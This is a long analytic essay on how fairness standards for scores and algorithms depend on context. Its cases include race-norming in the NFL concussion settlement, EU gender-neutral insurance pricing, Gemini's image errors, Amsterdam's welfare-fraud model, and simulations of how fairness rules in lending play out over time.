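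The timing of the changes also suggests that values mattered. The Black mathematician Kelly Miller had attacked racial explanations of this kind long before, and a researcher in apartheid South Africa had called for one lung standard for all workers. Horsfall and colleagues trace the wider reconsideration to the early 2020s, when the pandemic hit minority communities hardest and the murder of George Floyd led to widespread calls for reform. Most of the evidence that Brems and colleagues cite against race-specific lung equations appeared in 2022, after that reconsideration had begun. The new studies gave the Thoracic Society better grounds for its decision, but a change in attitudes to race may explain why so many researchers were looking for such evidence.

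More research could still narrow the dispute about lung function. Respondents to the 2024 survey rated a possible new equation that would include factors such as seated height about as highly as the current race-neutral one. The new equation could show how much of the gap between racial groups reflects body proportions, so doctors would no longer need race to account for that part. They would still have to decide whether to compare a patient who grew up breathing polluted air to others who did or to people who breathed clean air.

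## Why one standard suits one use and not another

Doctors cannot judge how much an error in a lung test matters until they know the purpose of the test, since a low result can win a veteran a disability payment but cost a firefighter a job. Standards of fairness also depend on purpose. Four features of a decision do most to change which standard suits it:

- whether selection brings a benefit or a burden
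- whether places are limited, so that accepting one person means rejecting another
- which kind of error costs more, and who bears the cost
- whether a difference between the groups is relevant to the decision's purpose

### One score and three uses

Suppose a college scores new students on their chance of finishing the first year. Each score is either high, meaning a 90% chance, or low, meaning a 40% chance. The score is calibrated, so these rates hold in both groups.

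| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a high score | 80 | 40 |
| of whom finish | 72 | 36 |
| Students with a low score | 20 | 60 |
| of whom finish | 8 | 24 |
| Base rate of finishing | 80% | 60% |

The college has 60 scholarships and draws lots among the 120 high scorers. Each has a 50% chance, and about 40 scholarships go to Group A and 20 to Group B. Equal outcome would require 30 for each group. The same share of scholarship holders would finish, but a high scorer's chance of a scholarship would fall to 37.5% in Group A and rise to 75% in Group B. Because the number of scholarships is fixed, each extra one for Group B means one fewer for Group A. The students in Group A have a strong complaint if the scholarship rewards preparation, but a much weaker one if it exists to make up for bad schools and bad schools caused the gap.

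Now suppose that some people enrol only to collect student aid and then disappear, so the college investigates everyone with a low score. Among the students who would finish, it investigates 8 of 80 in Group A (10%) and 24 of 60 in Group B (40%). These students have done nothing wrong, and an investigation could delay money they need for rent. Error-rate balance is a sensible check here because it compares the burden on innocent students in each group. The college can also spare one student without investigating another, for instance by looking first for people who never attended a class. The difference in dropout rates between the groups has little relevance, because most students who drop out have not committed fraud, and a group that drops out more often need not commit fraud more often.

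Finally, the college offers extra tutoring to everyone with a low score. The 24 students in Group B who would have finished anyway can decline, so the serious mistake is to miss a student who needs help. Among those who will not finish, the offer misses 8 of 20 in Group A (40%) but 4 of 40 in Group B (10%). Group A now has reason to complain, although nobody's score has changed. If the college had enough tutors, it could make the offer to everyone. Otherwise, it would need to know who would benefit most, which a score for finishing does not measure.

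### Race norms in the clinic

In a legal settlement over brain injuries in American football, an institution applied a standard taken from another use. In 2011, retired players began suing the National Football League (NFL), accusing its leaders of minimising the risks of repeated brain injury. A judge approved the settlement in 2015. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Timely medical reports remain a challenge for NFL’s concussion settlement program* (2025), the settlement pays between $25,000 and $5 million to players with neurocognitive impairment or certain brain diseases.

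Psychologists cannot tell from a raw test score whether someone's mind has declined, because healthy people's scores vary too, so they compare the score with norms, the scores of healthy people of a similar age, sex and education. Race-specific norms also match people by race.

Suppose healthy White people average 50 on a test and healthy Black people average 45, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The psychologist treats a score 1.5 standard deviations below the average for the person's group as a sign of impairment, so the cut-off is 35 for White people and 30 for Black people. If a White man and a Black man both score 32, only the White man counts as impaired. If both scored 50 before they played football, the White man reaches his cut-off after losing 15 points, while the Black man has to lose 20.

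Gasquoine (2009), in *Race-Norming of Neuropsychological Tests*, says that race norms were meant to reduce false positives. If scores in the example follow a bell curve, a single cut-off of 35 would label about 7% of healthy White people and 16% of healthy Black people as impaired. Using a cut-off of 30 for Black people would lower their rate to about 7%. Gasquoine warns, however, that the effect of race norms on false negatives was unknown.

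The American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology's *Position Statement on Use of Race as a Factor* (2021) attributes racial differences in average scores mainly to people's surroundings, including schooling, health care, exposure to pollution and experience of discrimination. Race was used as a proxy for all of these. The statement also explains why the worse error depends on the setting. In a school, a false positive can stigmatise a child, while a false negative can deny the child support. In a clinic, the same errors can lead to needless treatment or delay useful treatment. In a lawsuit, a false positive can produce an excessive award, and a false negative can leave an injured person with nothing.

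### Race norms in the settlement

Doctors developed the norms in the 1990s as a crude way to allow for a patient's socioeconomic background. Experts cited in *Judge approves plan between NFL, players to eliminate racial bias* (Dale, 2022) said nobody had intended them to determine payouts in a court settlement. But both the NFL and the players' lawyers accepted them in 2015.

A clinician who suspects that a norm is misleading can talk to the patient's family or order more tests. The settlement needed a rule that would treat thousands of claims alike, so the norms could determine who got paid. A false negative could now cost a player a large award, since dementia awards averaged about $600,000. A false positive cost the league money but did not take an award from another player. Dale reported that ending the practice could add $100 million or more to the NFL's bill.

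The relevance of the group difference also changed. The settlement compensates players for a loss, so the ideal comparison is with each player's own ability before the injuries. The average score of other Black people is weak evidence of that earlier ability, especially for a player who went to good schools.

Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, two Black former players, sued over the norms in August 2020. Leigh (2020) reports in *‘Race Norming’ Blamed for Denying Payouts to Ex-NFL Players With Dementia* that NFL-approved doctors had found impairment equivalent to mild or moderate dementia in both men. After a second evaluation, the NFL said Henry's adjusted scores were within the normal range for Black people. It used the same kind of adjustment to appeal against Davenport's claim.

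Good Morning America's *Judge orders NFL, class counsel to ‘address the concerns’ about race-norming* describes an attempt to measure the effect of race-based norms. A neuropsychologist rescored tests of 85 Black former players, recorded by about 40 clinicians between 2016 and 2020. Of these players, 34 met the criteria for payment when scored as if they were White, but only 10 of them did with the recommended race adjustment. A players' lawyer had requested the analysis and the sample was not random, so it cannot give the rate for all Black claimants. The comparison does isolate the effect of the norms, because each player's raw answers stayed the same.

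The NFL said its rules allowed clinicians to consider race but did not require it. The clinicians' emails suggest they had less freedom. One wrote that anyone who departed from the formula faced "multiple inquiries". According to Athletic Business' *NFL to End Race-Based Brain Testing in $1B Settlement*, the NFL appealed some awards to Black players because the doctors had not applied the adjustment.

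The judge dismissed the lawsuit in 2021 as an improper attack on the settlement, but ordered the NFL and the players' lead lawyers to address the norms. In March 2022 she approved their new agreement, which removed race from the scoring and barred the league from challenging a claim on the grounds that a doctor had left race out. Good Morning America's *NFL, former players reach agreement to end race-norming in concussion settlement program* reports that the league also agreed to fund a panel of experts to develop permanent race-neutral norms.

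WHYY's *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* (2022) reports the first results. Of 646 Black players whose tests the programme rescored, 61 now qualified as having early to moderate dementia, with awards averaging more than $600,000. Nearly 250 others had milder dementia and qualified for up to $35,000 of further testing and treatment. These players had the best chance of success because they had met the other requirements, so the rate among thousands of other Black retirees would probably be lower.

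Rescoring corrected the unequal threshold, but it could not show how many of these men had dementia. The old norms may have missed real cases, while under the new ones some healthy men who had poor schooling may receive awards. The American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology supports removing race, but says that just deleting it or comparing everyone with White people will not be enough. Leigh reports that the psychologist Katherine Possin would instead measure factors such as literacy, quality of education and occupation for every player, and leave the diagnosis to clinical judgement.

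The doubt about accuracy is a reason to improve the norms, but a weak reason to keep the old ones. When nobody knows a player's original ability, someone has to bear the risk of error. Under the race norms, Black players bore more of that risk than White players with the same score, although the settlement was meant to compensate them too.

The Employment Service had used the same basic technique when it ranked job seekers within their own racial groups. High scorers received the benefit there, so comparison with a lower-scoring group helped Black applicants. In the football settlement, low scorers received the benefit, so the same comparison hurt Black players. Someone can object to both policies by appealing to equal treatment, but supporting norming in employment while opposing it in the settlement requires another principle, such as a duty not to add to a disadvantage that past wrongs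 created.

The NFL's separate disability plans told doctors to stop using race adjustments in June 2021 but did not change earlier decisions. Bloomberg Law's *NFL Benefit Plans Strike Deal Over Cognitive Test Race-Norming* (2026) reports that the plans agreed in 2026 to rescore the tests that non-White players had taken since 2012, while denying wrongdoing. Beasley Allen's *NFL Players’ Disability Class Case Receives Preliminary Approval* (2026), a press release from the players' lawyers, says a judge gave the deal preliminary approval and set a final hearing for September 16.

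### Actuarial fairness and the Test-Achats ruling

The football norms were a rough guess about each player's past. Insurers often have much better statistics about groups, and many defend a standard called actuarial fairness, which requires each customer's premium to match the claims the insurer expects from people with the same known risks. This resembles calibration, because the premium should match the average cost of claims in every group.

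Suppose that in a year one young man in ten and one young woman in twenty have a car accident, and that each accident costs €4,000. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit, the actuarially fair premiums are €400 for men and €200 for women. If equal numbers of men and women buy insurance, a single premium would be €300. Each woman would then pay €100 more than her expected claims, and each man €100 less.

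A European Union directive on equal treatment banned differences in insurance premiums and benefits between men and women in new contracts after December 21, 2007. But it let member states keep proportionate differences where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer group, challenged this exemption. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court* (2011) declared the exemption invalid from December 21, 2012. The court reasoned that an exemption with no time limit worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment between men and women.

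The ruling did not depend on the statistics being wrong. European insurers protested that price differences rested on solid actuarial evidence and warned that some customers would have to pay more, according to JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011). Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who had advised the Court, objected that insurers were using sex as a substitute for other features that distinguish customers. In her opinion, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, she wrote that people's use of stimulants and the sports they play cannot "from the outset be linked to one or other of the sexes".

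Kokott's objection exposes a gap in actuarial fairness. A woman's expected claims depend on which of her traits the insurer considers. Her fair premium might be €200 if the insurer knows only her sex, and €500 if it also knows that she drives long distances at night. Both prices could be calibrated for the groups the insurer has chosen. An insurer can therefore use the standard to price a given set of traits, but not to decide which traits it may use. Sex is easy to record, but a careful driver cannot change it to get a lower price.

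The single price favours women in some kinds of insurance and men in others. CMS's *Insurance*, a law firm's note, predicted that women would pay more for car insurance and men would get smaller annuities, which are pensions bought with a lump sum. Suppose a man with 20 years left to live and a woman with 25, based on average life expectancy, each pay €100,000 for an annuity. Ignoring interest, actuarial fairness gives him €5,000 a year and her €4,000. A single rate gives both about €4,444. She gains because women live longer on average, just as young men gain from single car premiums because they have more accidents.

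Insurers have a stronger argument when customers can refuse to buy. If half of the women in the car example gave up their insurance, the average cost per remaining customer would rise from €300 to about €333, and more women might then leave. This risk is smaller for car insurance, which drivers in the EU must have, than for optional life insurance. The same group difference can also be acceptable in one field but not another. The new kidney equation still uses sex because its purpose is to estimate a patient's kidney function, not to share out the cost of illness.

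### When models should distinguish between groups

The question of relevance also applies to language and image models, even when they do not select anyone. In February 2024, Google paused the generation of images of people in its AI system Gemini, three weeks after launching the feature. According to MobileSyrup, users had asked for Nazi-era German soldiers and received racially diverse ones. The tool had also added non-White people to pictures of the American Founding Fathers.

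In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, admitted that Gemini's image generator had "missed the mark". He explained that Google had tuned it to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests that clearly should not show a range. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent staff a note promising better testing and launch procedures.

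Variety is a reasonable default for a picture of "a doctor", because the request doesn't specify race or sex and a model might otherwise draw only White men. A picture of German soldiers in the 1940s, however, should mostly reflect what those soldiers looked like. Google applied its adjustment for variety without considering whether group differences were relevant, so the same adjustment could work for the doctor and make the picture of the soldiers inaccurate.

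In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can tell such cases apart. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half of each set and treats them the same in the other half. One question in the legal set is whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews, which American law allows.

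Facts determine the answers in the four descriptive sets, while the answers in the four normative sets depend on values that Wang and colleagues state openly. One normative set is about whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or White Americans into an occupation. A person who opposes affirmative action would reject some of the answers marked as correct, so Wang and colleagues let users choose which sets to apply and advise against averaging them.

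Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction between groups on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the total of those answers and the times the model singles out a group when it should treat the groups the same. Suppose a model is right on 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly singles out a group on 200 of 1,000 questions that call for equal treatment. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75. A model that always treats groups the same would score 0 for difference awareness.

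Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored between 0.95 and 1 on popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. The older tests could not reveal the problem because 32 of the 37 that Wang and colleagues reviewed rewarded models for ignoring group differences. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

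Instructions to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after such an instruction it said that neither sex was. Instructions to notice differences made the models distinguish between groups more often, both when they should and when they shouldn't, and no single instruction indicated which situation applied.

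Newer models have replaced all ten, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The questions mostly reflect American law and Western values, and a model's multiple-choice answers may not predict how it would write a reference or a story. The result about instructions is more general, because an instruction to treat everyone the same contains no information about when a difference matters.

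### Moving a method between settings

In a 2019 paper on fairness and abstraction, Andrew Selbst and colleagues called this kind of mistake the portability trap. A method that works in one social setting can mislead or do harm in another. Computer scientists value reusable tools, and a fairness method looks easy to reuse because its formulas contain only scores, groups and outcomes. The formula for error-rate balance is the same for a fraud investigation and an offer of tutoring, although a false positive is a serious burden in the first case and a minor inconvenience in the second.

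The same paper describes a framing trap, in which designers study the algorithm and leave out the people and institutions around it. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks fairness research attracts engineers and statisticians partly because this narrow focus gives them a clean technical problem. In the football settlement, someone who studied only the norms could have confirmed that they reduced false positives among healthy Black people. Seeing the harm required looking at how the settlement used the scores.

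The political philosopher Michael Walzer gave a broader reason to expect standards to differ. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argued that the right principle for distributing a good depends on what that good means to the people who share it. In his view, medical care should follow need, public offices should go to qualified people, and buyers and sellers can trade ordinary goods as they like. Injustice often arises when an advantage in one sphere brings advantages in another, as when rich people buy public offices.

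On this view, a college can consistently award a prize for achievement and give tutoring to those who need it most. Walzer's theory is less helpful when people disagree about what a good means. Customers should perhaps pay for their own risk if insurance is an ordinary product, but a single price seems fairer if it is a way to share misfortune. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that Walzer relied on shared meanings where people in fact disagreed. Walzer allowed for disagreement and thought a just society should give people ways to argue over it and settle it, but the choice of standard then depends largely on the procedure for settling disputes rather than on the meaning of the good.

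### Whether institutions can choose a flattering standard

If the right standard depends on context, an institution could describe its context in whatever way makes its results look best. Narayanan gives reasons to take this worry seriously. Companies advertise that their automated hiring tools have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether the tools predict job performance. One tool gave the same video interview a much higher score after testers digitally added glasses or a bookshelf.

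An audit that checks only for equal outcomes and error-rate balance can miss a tool that doesn't work. A tool that scored applicants at random would, on average, meet both standards, but it would be useless to the employer and waste the applicants' time. A company with a weak product therefore has a reason to prefer this kind of audit to one that checks the product's predictions.

Fixing one standard for every use would not stop institutions from getting the standard that suits them, because they could lobby for it. It would also mean a bad standard for some uses. Outside scrutiny is better protection, because outsiders can check most of the features that make a standard suitable, including whether places are limited, what happens to a person after selection and how much harm each error does. The NFL was right that clinicians had long used race norms, but clinicians used them for diagnosis,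 and anyone could see that a missed diagnosis had different consequences in a compensation scheme.

An institution has some freedom in how it describes its purpose. A college can call a scholarship a reward for merit one year and a way to widen access the next. It would have less freedom to do this if it had to state the purpose before seeing the results, and then publish the results under rival standards too. *Beyond the cut-off*, on tests for mild cognitive impairment, similarly recommends that clinicians openly justify any adjustment and report its effect on false positives and false negatives.

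Openness alone may not be enough. The football settlement's manual recommended the race adjustment in writing, yet the practice went largely unnoticed for several years. A table of awards by race might have revealed it sooner. The people harmed by the adjustment also had little say. When new negotiations were ordered, the lawyer for Henry and Davenport complained that the judge had asked the parties who created the system to fix it.

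Narayanan recommends using fairness metrics only as diagnostics and giving people explanations and a right of appeal. An appeal protects people only if they can challenge the standard as well as how it was applied. In the football settlement, the league used appeals to enforce the race norms when doctors left them out.

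## What happens to a corrected score over the years

A score can meet a suitable fairness standard exactly at launch and miss it a few years later, even if the institution changes nothing. The cause may be drift that began outside the institution, or feedback, in which the institution's own decisions change people's later scores. For example, a loan can leave a borrower more or less able to repay the next one.

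### Thresholds that no longer fit the applicants

Suppose a lender wants equal outcome and uses separate thresholds to get it. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the average is 60 in Group A and 50 in Group B. The lender sets the thresholds at 65 and 55. If a group has average μ, standard deviation σ and threshold t, the share the lender approves is

P(S > t) = 1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ),

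where Φ(z) is the share of people who score less than z standard deviations above the average. Both thresholds are half a standard deviation above the group's average, so the lender approves 31% of each group. The scores then change, but the lender keeps the old thresholds:

| Change in scores | Approved in Group A | Approved in Group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 31% |
| Both groups rise by 5 points | 50% | 50% |
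| Only Group B rises by 5 points | 31% | 50% |
| Only Group B falls by 5 points | 31% | 16% |
| Group B's standard deviation grows to 15 | 31% | 37% |

A rise of five points in one group opens a gap of 19 percentage points. The lender could close it by moving Group B's threshold to 60, or prevent it by using within-group norming and updating the ranks every year.

However, equal approval rates may no longer be the right aim. If Group B's incomes have risen, the reason for the correction may be weaker. But if discouraged people in Group B have stopped applying, applicants' average score has risen without anyone becoming better off. The lender cannot tell which has happened from current applicants' scores alone.

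Drift can also change what a score means without changing anyone's score. Suppose a hospital's formula correctly estimates a 20% risk of complications after surgery for some patients in both Group A and Group B. A new treatment then halves the risk, but mostly reaches patients in Group A. The score is now too high for Group A and still about right for Group B, so it is no longer calibrated. The hospital would discover this only by following up patients. A lender that predicts repayment over two years would learn of a similar change up to two years late.

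### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tested a corrected model on real welfare applications and found that it was still unfair. The model, Smart Check, helped staff decide which applications to investigate, according to *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The city began work on it in 2021 and ended it in September 2023. The city later gave journalists several versions of the model and data from the pilot in response to a public records request, according to the Pulitzer Center. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published their investigation in 2025.

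Amsterdam took more care than some other authorities. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam admitted that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam consulted academics and outside experts, and corrected its model when early tests showed ethnic bias.

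*Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a post by the technology commentator The Digital Speaker, says that Smart Check used 15 criteria, none of them a sensitive trait, and that the city reweighted its training data. Suppose a city's old files cover 400 migrants, of whom investigators marked 160 (40%) as suspect, and 600 other applicants, of whom they marked 120 (20%). The overall rate is 28%. In a common form of reweighting, analysts give each marked migrant a weight of 28/40 = 0.7 and each other marked applicant a weight of 28/20 = 1.4. Unmarked migrants get a weight of 72/60 = 1.2, and other unmarked applicants get 72/80 = 0.9. Both groups then have a weighted rate of 28%, so migrant status no longer predicts the mark in the weighted files.

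These weights balance migrants against other applicants, but not men against women. They also reflect the old files, so they may not suit later applicants.

Accounts of the pilot differ somewhat. The Rainforest Journalism Fund says some biases remained, including one against women. The Digital Speaker describes more of a reversal, in which the model first unfairly targeted migrants and men, and later Dutch nationals and women. In both accounts the pilot was biased against women, and the city abandoned the model.

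The case is better evidence that a correction can fail in live use than that drift caused the failure. Drift could explain the result if the pilot's applicants differed from the people in the old files, but the reweighting may also have moved errors from one group to another, or the short pilot may have produced an unusual sample.

### How a loan changes the next score

Much of the research on feedback starts from a lending model by Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their main example, a borrower who repays gains 75 points of credit score and one who defaults loses 150. If ρ is the chance of repayment, the expected change in the score is

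Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150.

The expected change in a borrower's score is positive only if ρ, the probability of repayment, is above 150/225, or two thirds. Below that, a loan lowers the borrower's score on average, while the model assumes that a refusal has no effect.

Suppose the lender earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default. Its average profit per loan, 100ρ − 400(1 − ρ), is positive only if the chance of repayment, ρ, is above 80%. A lender interested only in profit therefore refuses applicants whose chance of repaying is between 67% and 80%, although a loan would raise their scores on average.

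Take a disadvantaged group of 100 people:

| Chance of repaying | People | Expected change in score | Lender's average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | +52.5 | $50 |
| 75% | 20 | +18.75 | −$25 |
| 60% | 20 | −15 | −$100 |
| 40% | 50 | −60 | −$200 |

Without a fairness rule, the lender approves only the ten people in the top row. A rule of equal outcome makes it approve more, starting with the best applicants. The effect on the group depends on how many more:

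| Share approved | Change in the group's average score | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +5.25 | None |
| 30% | +9 | Helps as much as possible |
| 50% | +6 | Helps |
| 55% | +3 | Scores rise, but less than without the rule |
| 60% | 0 | Gains and losses cancel out |
| 70% | −6 | Scores fall |

The average rises as long as each additional borrower has more than a two-thirds chance of repaying, and falls once the chance is lower. In this group, the rule helps if the shared approval rate is between 10% and about 51%. Above that, it does worse than no rule, and above 60% it lowers scores. Liu and colleagues prove that the curve always rises to a peak and then falls if people with higher scores benefit more from a loan.

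### Why small groups are at greater risk

The size of the disadvantaged group affects how much its approval rate rises. The rule requires the lender to approve both groups at the same rate, but the lender can choose the rate that earns the most. Suppose 70% of the advantaged group have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 40% chance. Without the rule, the lender would approve 70% of this group.

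If the groups are the same size, the lender weighs the $50 it earns on one more loan in the advantaged group against its loss on one more loan in the disadvantaged group. It loses $25 on each loan to people with a 75% chance of repaying, so it keeps lending. It would lose $100 on each loan to people with a 60% chance, so it stops at an approval rate of 30%, which happens to be the best rate for the disadvantaged group.

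Now suppose the disadvantaged group is 18% of a population of 10,000. Raising the approval rate by one percentage point means 82 more loans in the larger group and 18 more in the smaller one. The lender earns $4,100 on the larger group and loses at most $3,600 on the smaller one, even if new borrowers in the smaller group have only a 40% chance of repaying. The lender therefore raises the rate to 70%, and the disadvantaged group's average score falls by six points.

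Liu and colleagues found a similar effect when they applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, from a population that was 18% Black. Equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the lender four times what it earned on a repaid loan, but not when a default cost ten times what it earned. At the higher cost, the lender needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it lends much less to both groups, and equalising approval rates does not increase lending to Black borrowers enough to lower their average score.

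They also tested equal opportunity, the half of error-rate balance that requires people who would repay to have the same chance of approval in each group. It caused no fall in either case. But no standard is always best for borrowers, because equal opportunity can make a lender approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would without any rule.

Lenders may still have reason to use corrections despite these results. Under the model's assumptions, maximising profit never lowers a group's average score, but it can raise the score far less than is possible. A lender that underestimates how often a group repays also lends that group too little, which makes a correction more likely to help.

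Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender could instead raise the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the lender would approve 30% of the group and give up the $500 it had earned from them. This policy avoids lending to people whom a loan would probably hurt, but the lender has to know how loans affect scores.

### Many rounds of decisions

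The 2018 model covers only one round of lending. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues extended it to many rounds in a 2020 simulation, described in *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020). They compared a lender that maximised profit with one that also followed equal opportunity. The equal-opportunity lender gave the disadvantaged group many more loans, but more of these borrowers defaulted, so the gap in credit scores became wider than under the profit-maximising lender.

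Whether the group was better off depends on what matters to its members. A loan may pay for training or a car even if the borrower later misses payments, and the score does not reflect that benefit. But a lower score can make it harder to borrow later. Although the simulation measures both loans and scores, it cannot show how many additional loans would make up for a lower score.

Checking fairness one year at a time can miss a gap that appears over several years. Suppose that in year one a lender approves 50% of the applicants who would repay, and in year two it approves 80%, with the same rates for both groups. Group A has 20 such applicants in the first year and 80 in the second, while Group B has 80 and then 20. Over both years, the lender approves 74 of Group A's 100 but only 56 of Group B's. The lender met the standard each year, but the gap arose because most of Group B's applicants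 who would repay applied in the stricter year.

People may also respond to the policy itself. A 2020 study by Xueru Zhang and colleagues, reported in VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*, distinguishes a "leg-up" effect, in which acceptance helps people become more qualified, from a "lack of motivation" effect, in which easier acceptance leads them to make less effort. Fairness rules helped when the leg-up effect was stronger. When it was weaker, institutions would ideally use other measures to maintain motivation. A rule could also make the groups unequal if they had started out equal.

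Zhang and Hosoi (2024) studied mortgage decisions and found conditions under which any threshold a lender chooses perpetuates existing gaps in financial stability without further intervention.

Even a policy that eventually works may be unfair for a long time. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) built lending policies to reach equal opportunity in the long run. The two groups ended up with similar chances of getting and repaying a loan, but the differences were large during the first 20 steps. If each step were a two-year loan, those steps would take 40 years, and many applicants would never see the benefit.

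Equality may not last once a policy achieves it. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models two groups with the same advantages and finds that chance alone repeatedly drives them apart before they come together again. If one group's social connections give it even a slight advantage, the separation can become permanent. A lender that stopped monitoring after one year of equal approval rates could miss a later gap.

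### When fairness costs less in the long run

A lender that approves applicants below its break-even point loses money at first. If the loans improve their scores, it may earn some of that money back later. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, measure this cost as

price of fairness = 1 − (profit of the best fair policy) / (profit of the best policy),

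taking the worst case over all possible populations. A price of 0 means that fairness costs nothing, while a price close to 1 means that it costs almost all the profit. They call a policy fair if the difference between the groups' average scores after the decisions is no more than a limit α.

In a single round, the price can approach 1 as α approaches 0, even if the groups are nearly identical at the start. Over many rounds, however, simple investment policies can provably make the price low. These policies lend to people who are unprofitable now but whose scores should improve with a loan. In the lending example, these are the people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying.

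A lender that gave up all its profit for the first five of 100 rounds, and earned the usual amount in the other 95, would lose only 5% of the total. This helps a lender that expects to keep its customers for many years, but is less useful to one that may go bankrupt during those five rounds or whose customers take their improved scores to a competitor.

### The delayed cost of unfairness

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a lender would do better by choosing a fairer policy at the start. The lender gives fairness a weight λ between 0 and 1 and picks the thresholds that minimise

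(1 − λ) × (lender's loss) + λ × (unfairness).

The data come from before the policy takes effect. Everyone's score then changes according to whether they repaid, defaulted or were refused, and the lender applies the same thresholds again. A fairer policy counts as better if, on the changed population, it is at least as good for the lender and at least as fair, and strictly better on one of the two.

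The result depends on the definition of fairness. A Rawlsian policy, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is designed to reduce the burden on whichever group is worse off. An egalitarian policy is designed to reduce the difference between the groups, which may mean refusing more people in the advantaged group. If the burden is refusal itself, a perfectly egalitarian policy gives the groups equal outcomes.

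Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, for the Rawlsian policy, a higher weight on fairness beats very low weights if one main condition holds. Accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point must leave that person less costly to the lender, on average, than refusing them would.

Suppose a lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, and that repaying a first loan raises a person's chance of repaying the next one to 90%. A first loan to someone with a 5/6 chance of repaying, or about 83%, breaks even on average. If the person repays, the next loan earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If the person defaults, the lender refuses the next application and loses nothing more. Accepting the first application is therefore worth 5/6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.33 in the next round, while refusing it is worth nothing.

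An egalitarian policy must meet two more conditions. The lender must gain more from the disadvantaged group than it loses by refusing some profitable applicants from the advantaged group. The correction also must not go so far that it leaves the originally advantaged group worse off.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested these results on the 2003 credit data, with 500,000 simulated applicants, about 88% White and 12% Black. They assumed that a refusal lowered a score by 50 points and a default by 150. When repayment raised a score by 75 points, the lender's later loss fell as the Rawlsian policy approved more Black applicants. The egalitarian policy also raised the threshold for White applicants, from around 600 to 700 at one weight, and the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

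They then varied the gain from repayment under the Rawlsian policy:

| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weight below which a fairer policy is better | Threshold for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

A lender that ignored fairness would have set the threshold for Black applicants at about 655. The threshold for White applicants did not change. A lender has a stronger reason of its own to be generous when repaying a loan does more to improve a borrower's prospects.

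The comparison counts the lender's loss on the changed population but leaves out the loss from the first round. This omission hardly matters close to the break-even point, where the first loan costs almost nothing, but it could matter a lot for borrowers well below it. A borrower with a 75% chance of repaying costs the lender 0.5 on the first loan. If repayment raises the chance to 85%, the second loan earns only 0.1, and only three quarters of borrowers repay the first loan and receive a second. One further round would not recover the initial loss, although many might.

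### Gains that come from borrowers doing worse

A lender's losses can fall without borrowers benefiting. The lending example counts only the results of loans, but an institution may instead judge itself by accuracy, which also counts it as an error to refuse someone who would have repaid. The institution can then improve its record by making people less likely to repay.

Suppose an applicant has a 45% chance of repaying a loan, so an institution that refuses them has a 45% chance of being wrong. If it lends and the person defaults, their chance of repaying another loan might fall to 20%. Refusing their next application would then have only a 20% chance of being wrong. The institution would have become more accurate because its first loan damaged the borrower's finances.

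Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which repaying never raised a score and defaulting lowered it by 150 points. As the institution gave fairness more weight, it approved more Black applicants, their average chance of repaying fell, and its accuracy improved. When the researchers counted only the profits and losses on loans, the improvement disappeared.

Some measures of fairness can miss the harm that repeated refusals cause. Under equal opportunity, refusing someone a loan counts as a harm only if that person would have repaid it. If repeated refusals damage people's finances so much that they could no longer repay, further refusals stop counting as harms. An institution should therefore track people's actual chances of repayment as well as its own errors.

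Feedback can also remove the conflict between common fairness metrics, as Seamus Somerstep and colleagues showed in a 2024 paper cited by Valdrighi and colleagues. The theorems about static populations take unequal base rates as given, but a policy can change those rates if people respond to it by becoming more qualified. For example, if loans raised one group's repayment rate from 60% to 80%, the same as the other group's rate, one policy could satisfy several metrics at once.

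The groups' base rates could also become equal if the better-off group's rate fell to 60%. The standards would be just as compatible, but nobody would have gained.

### People who disappear from the data

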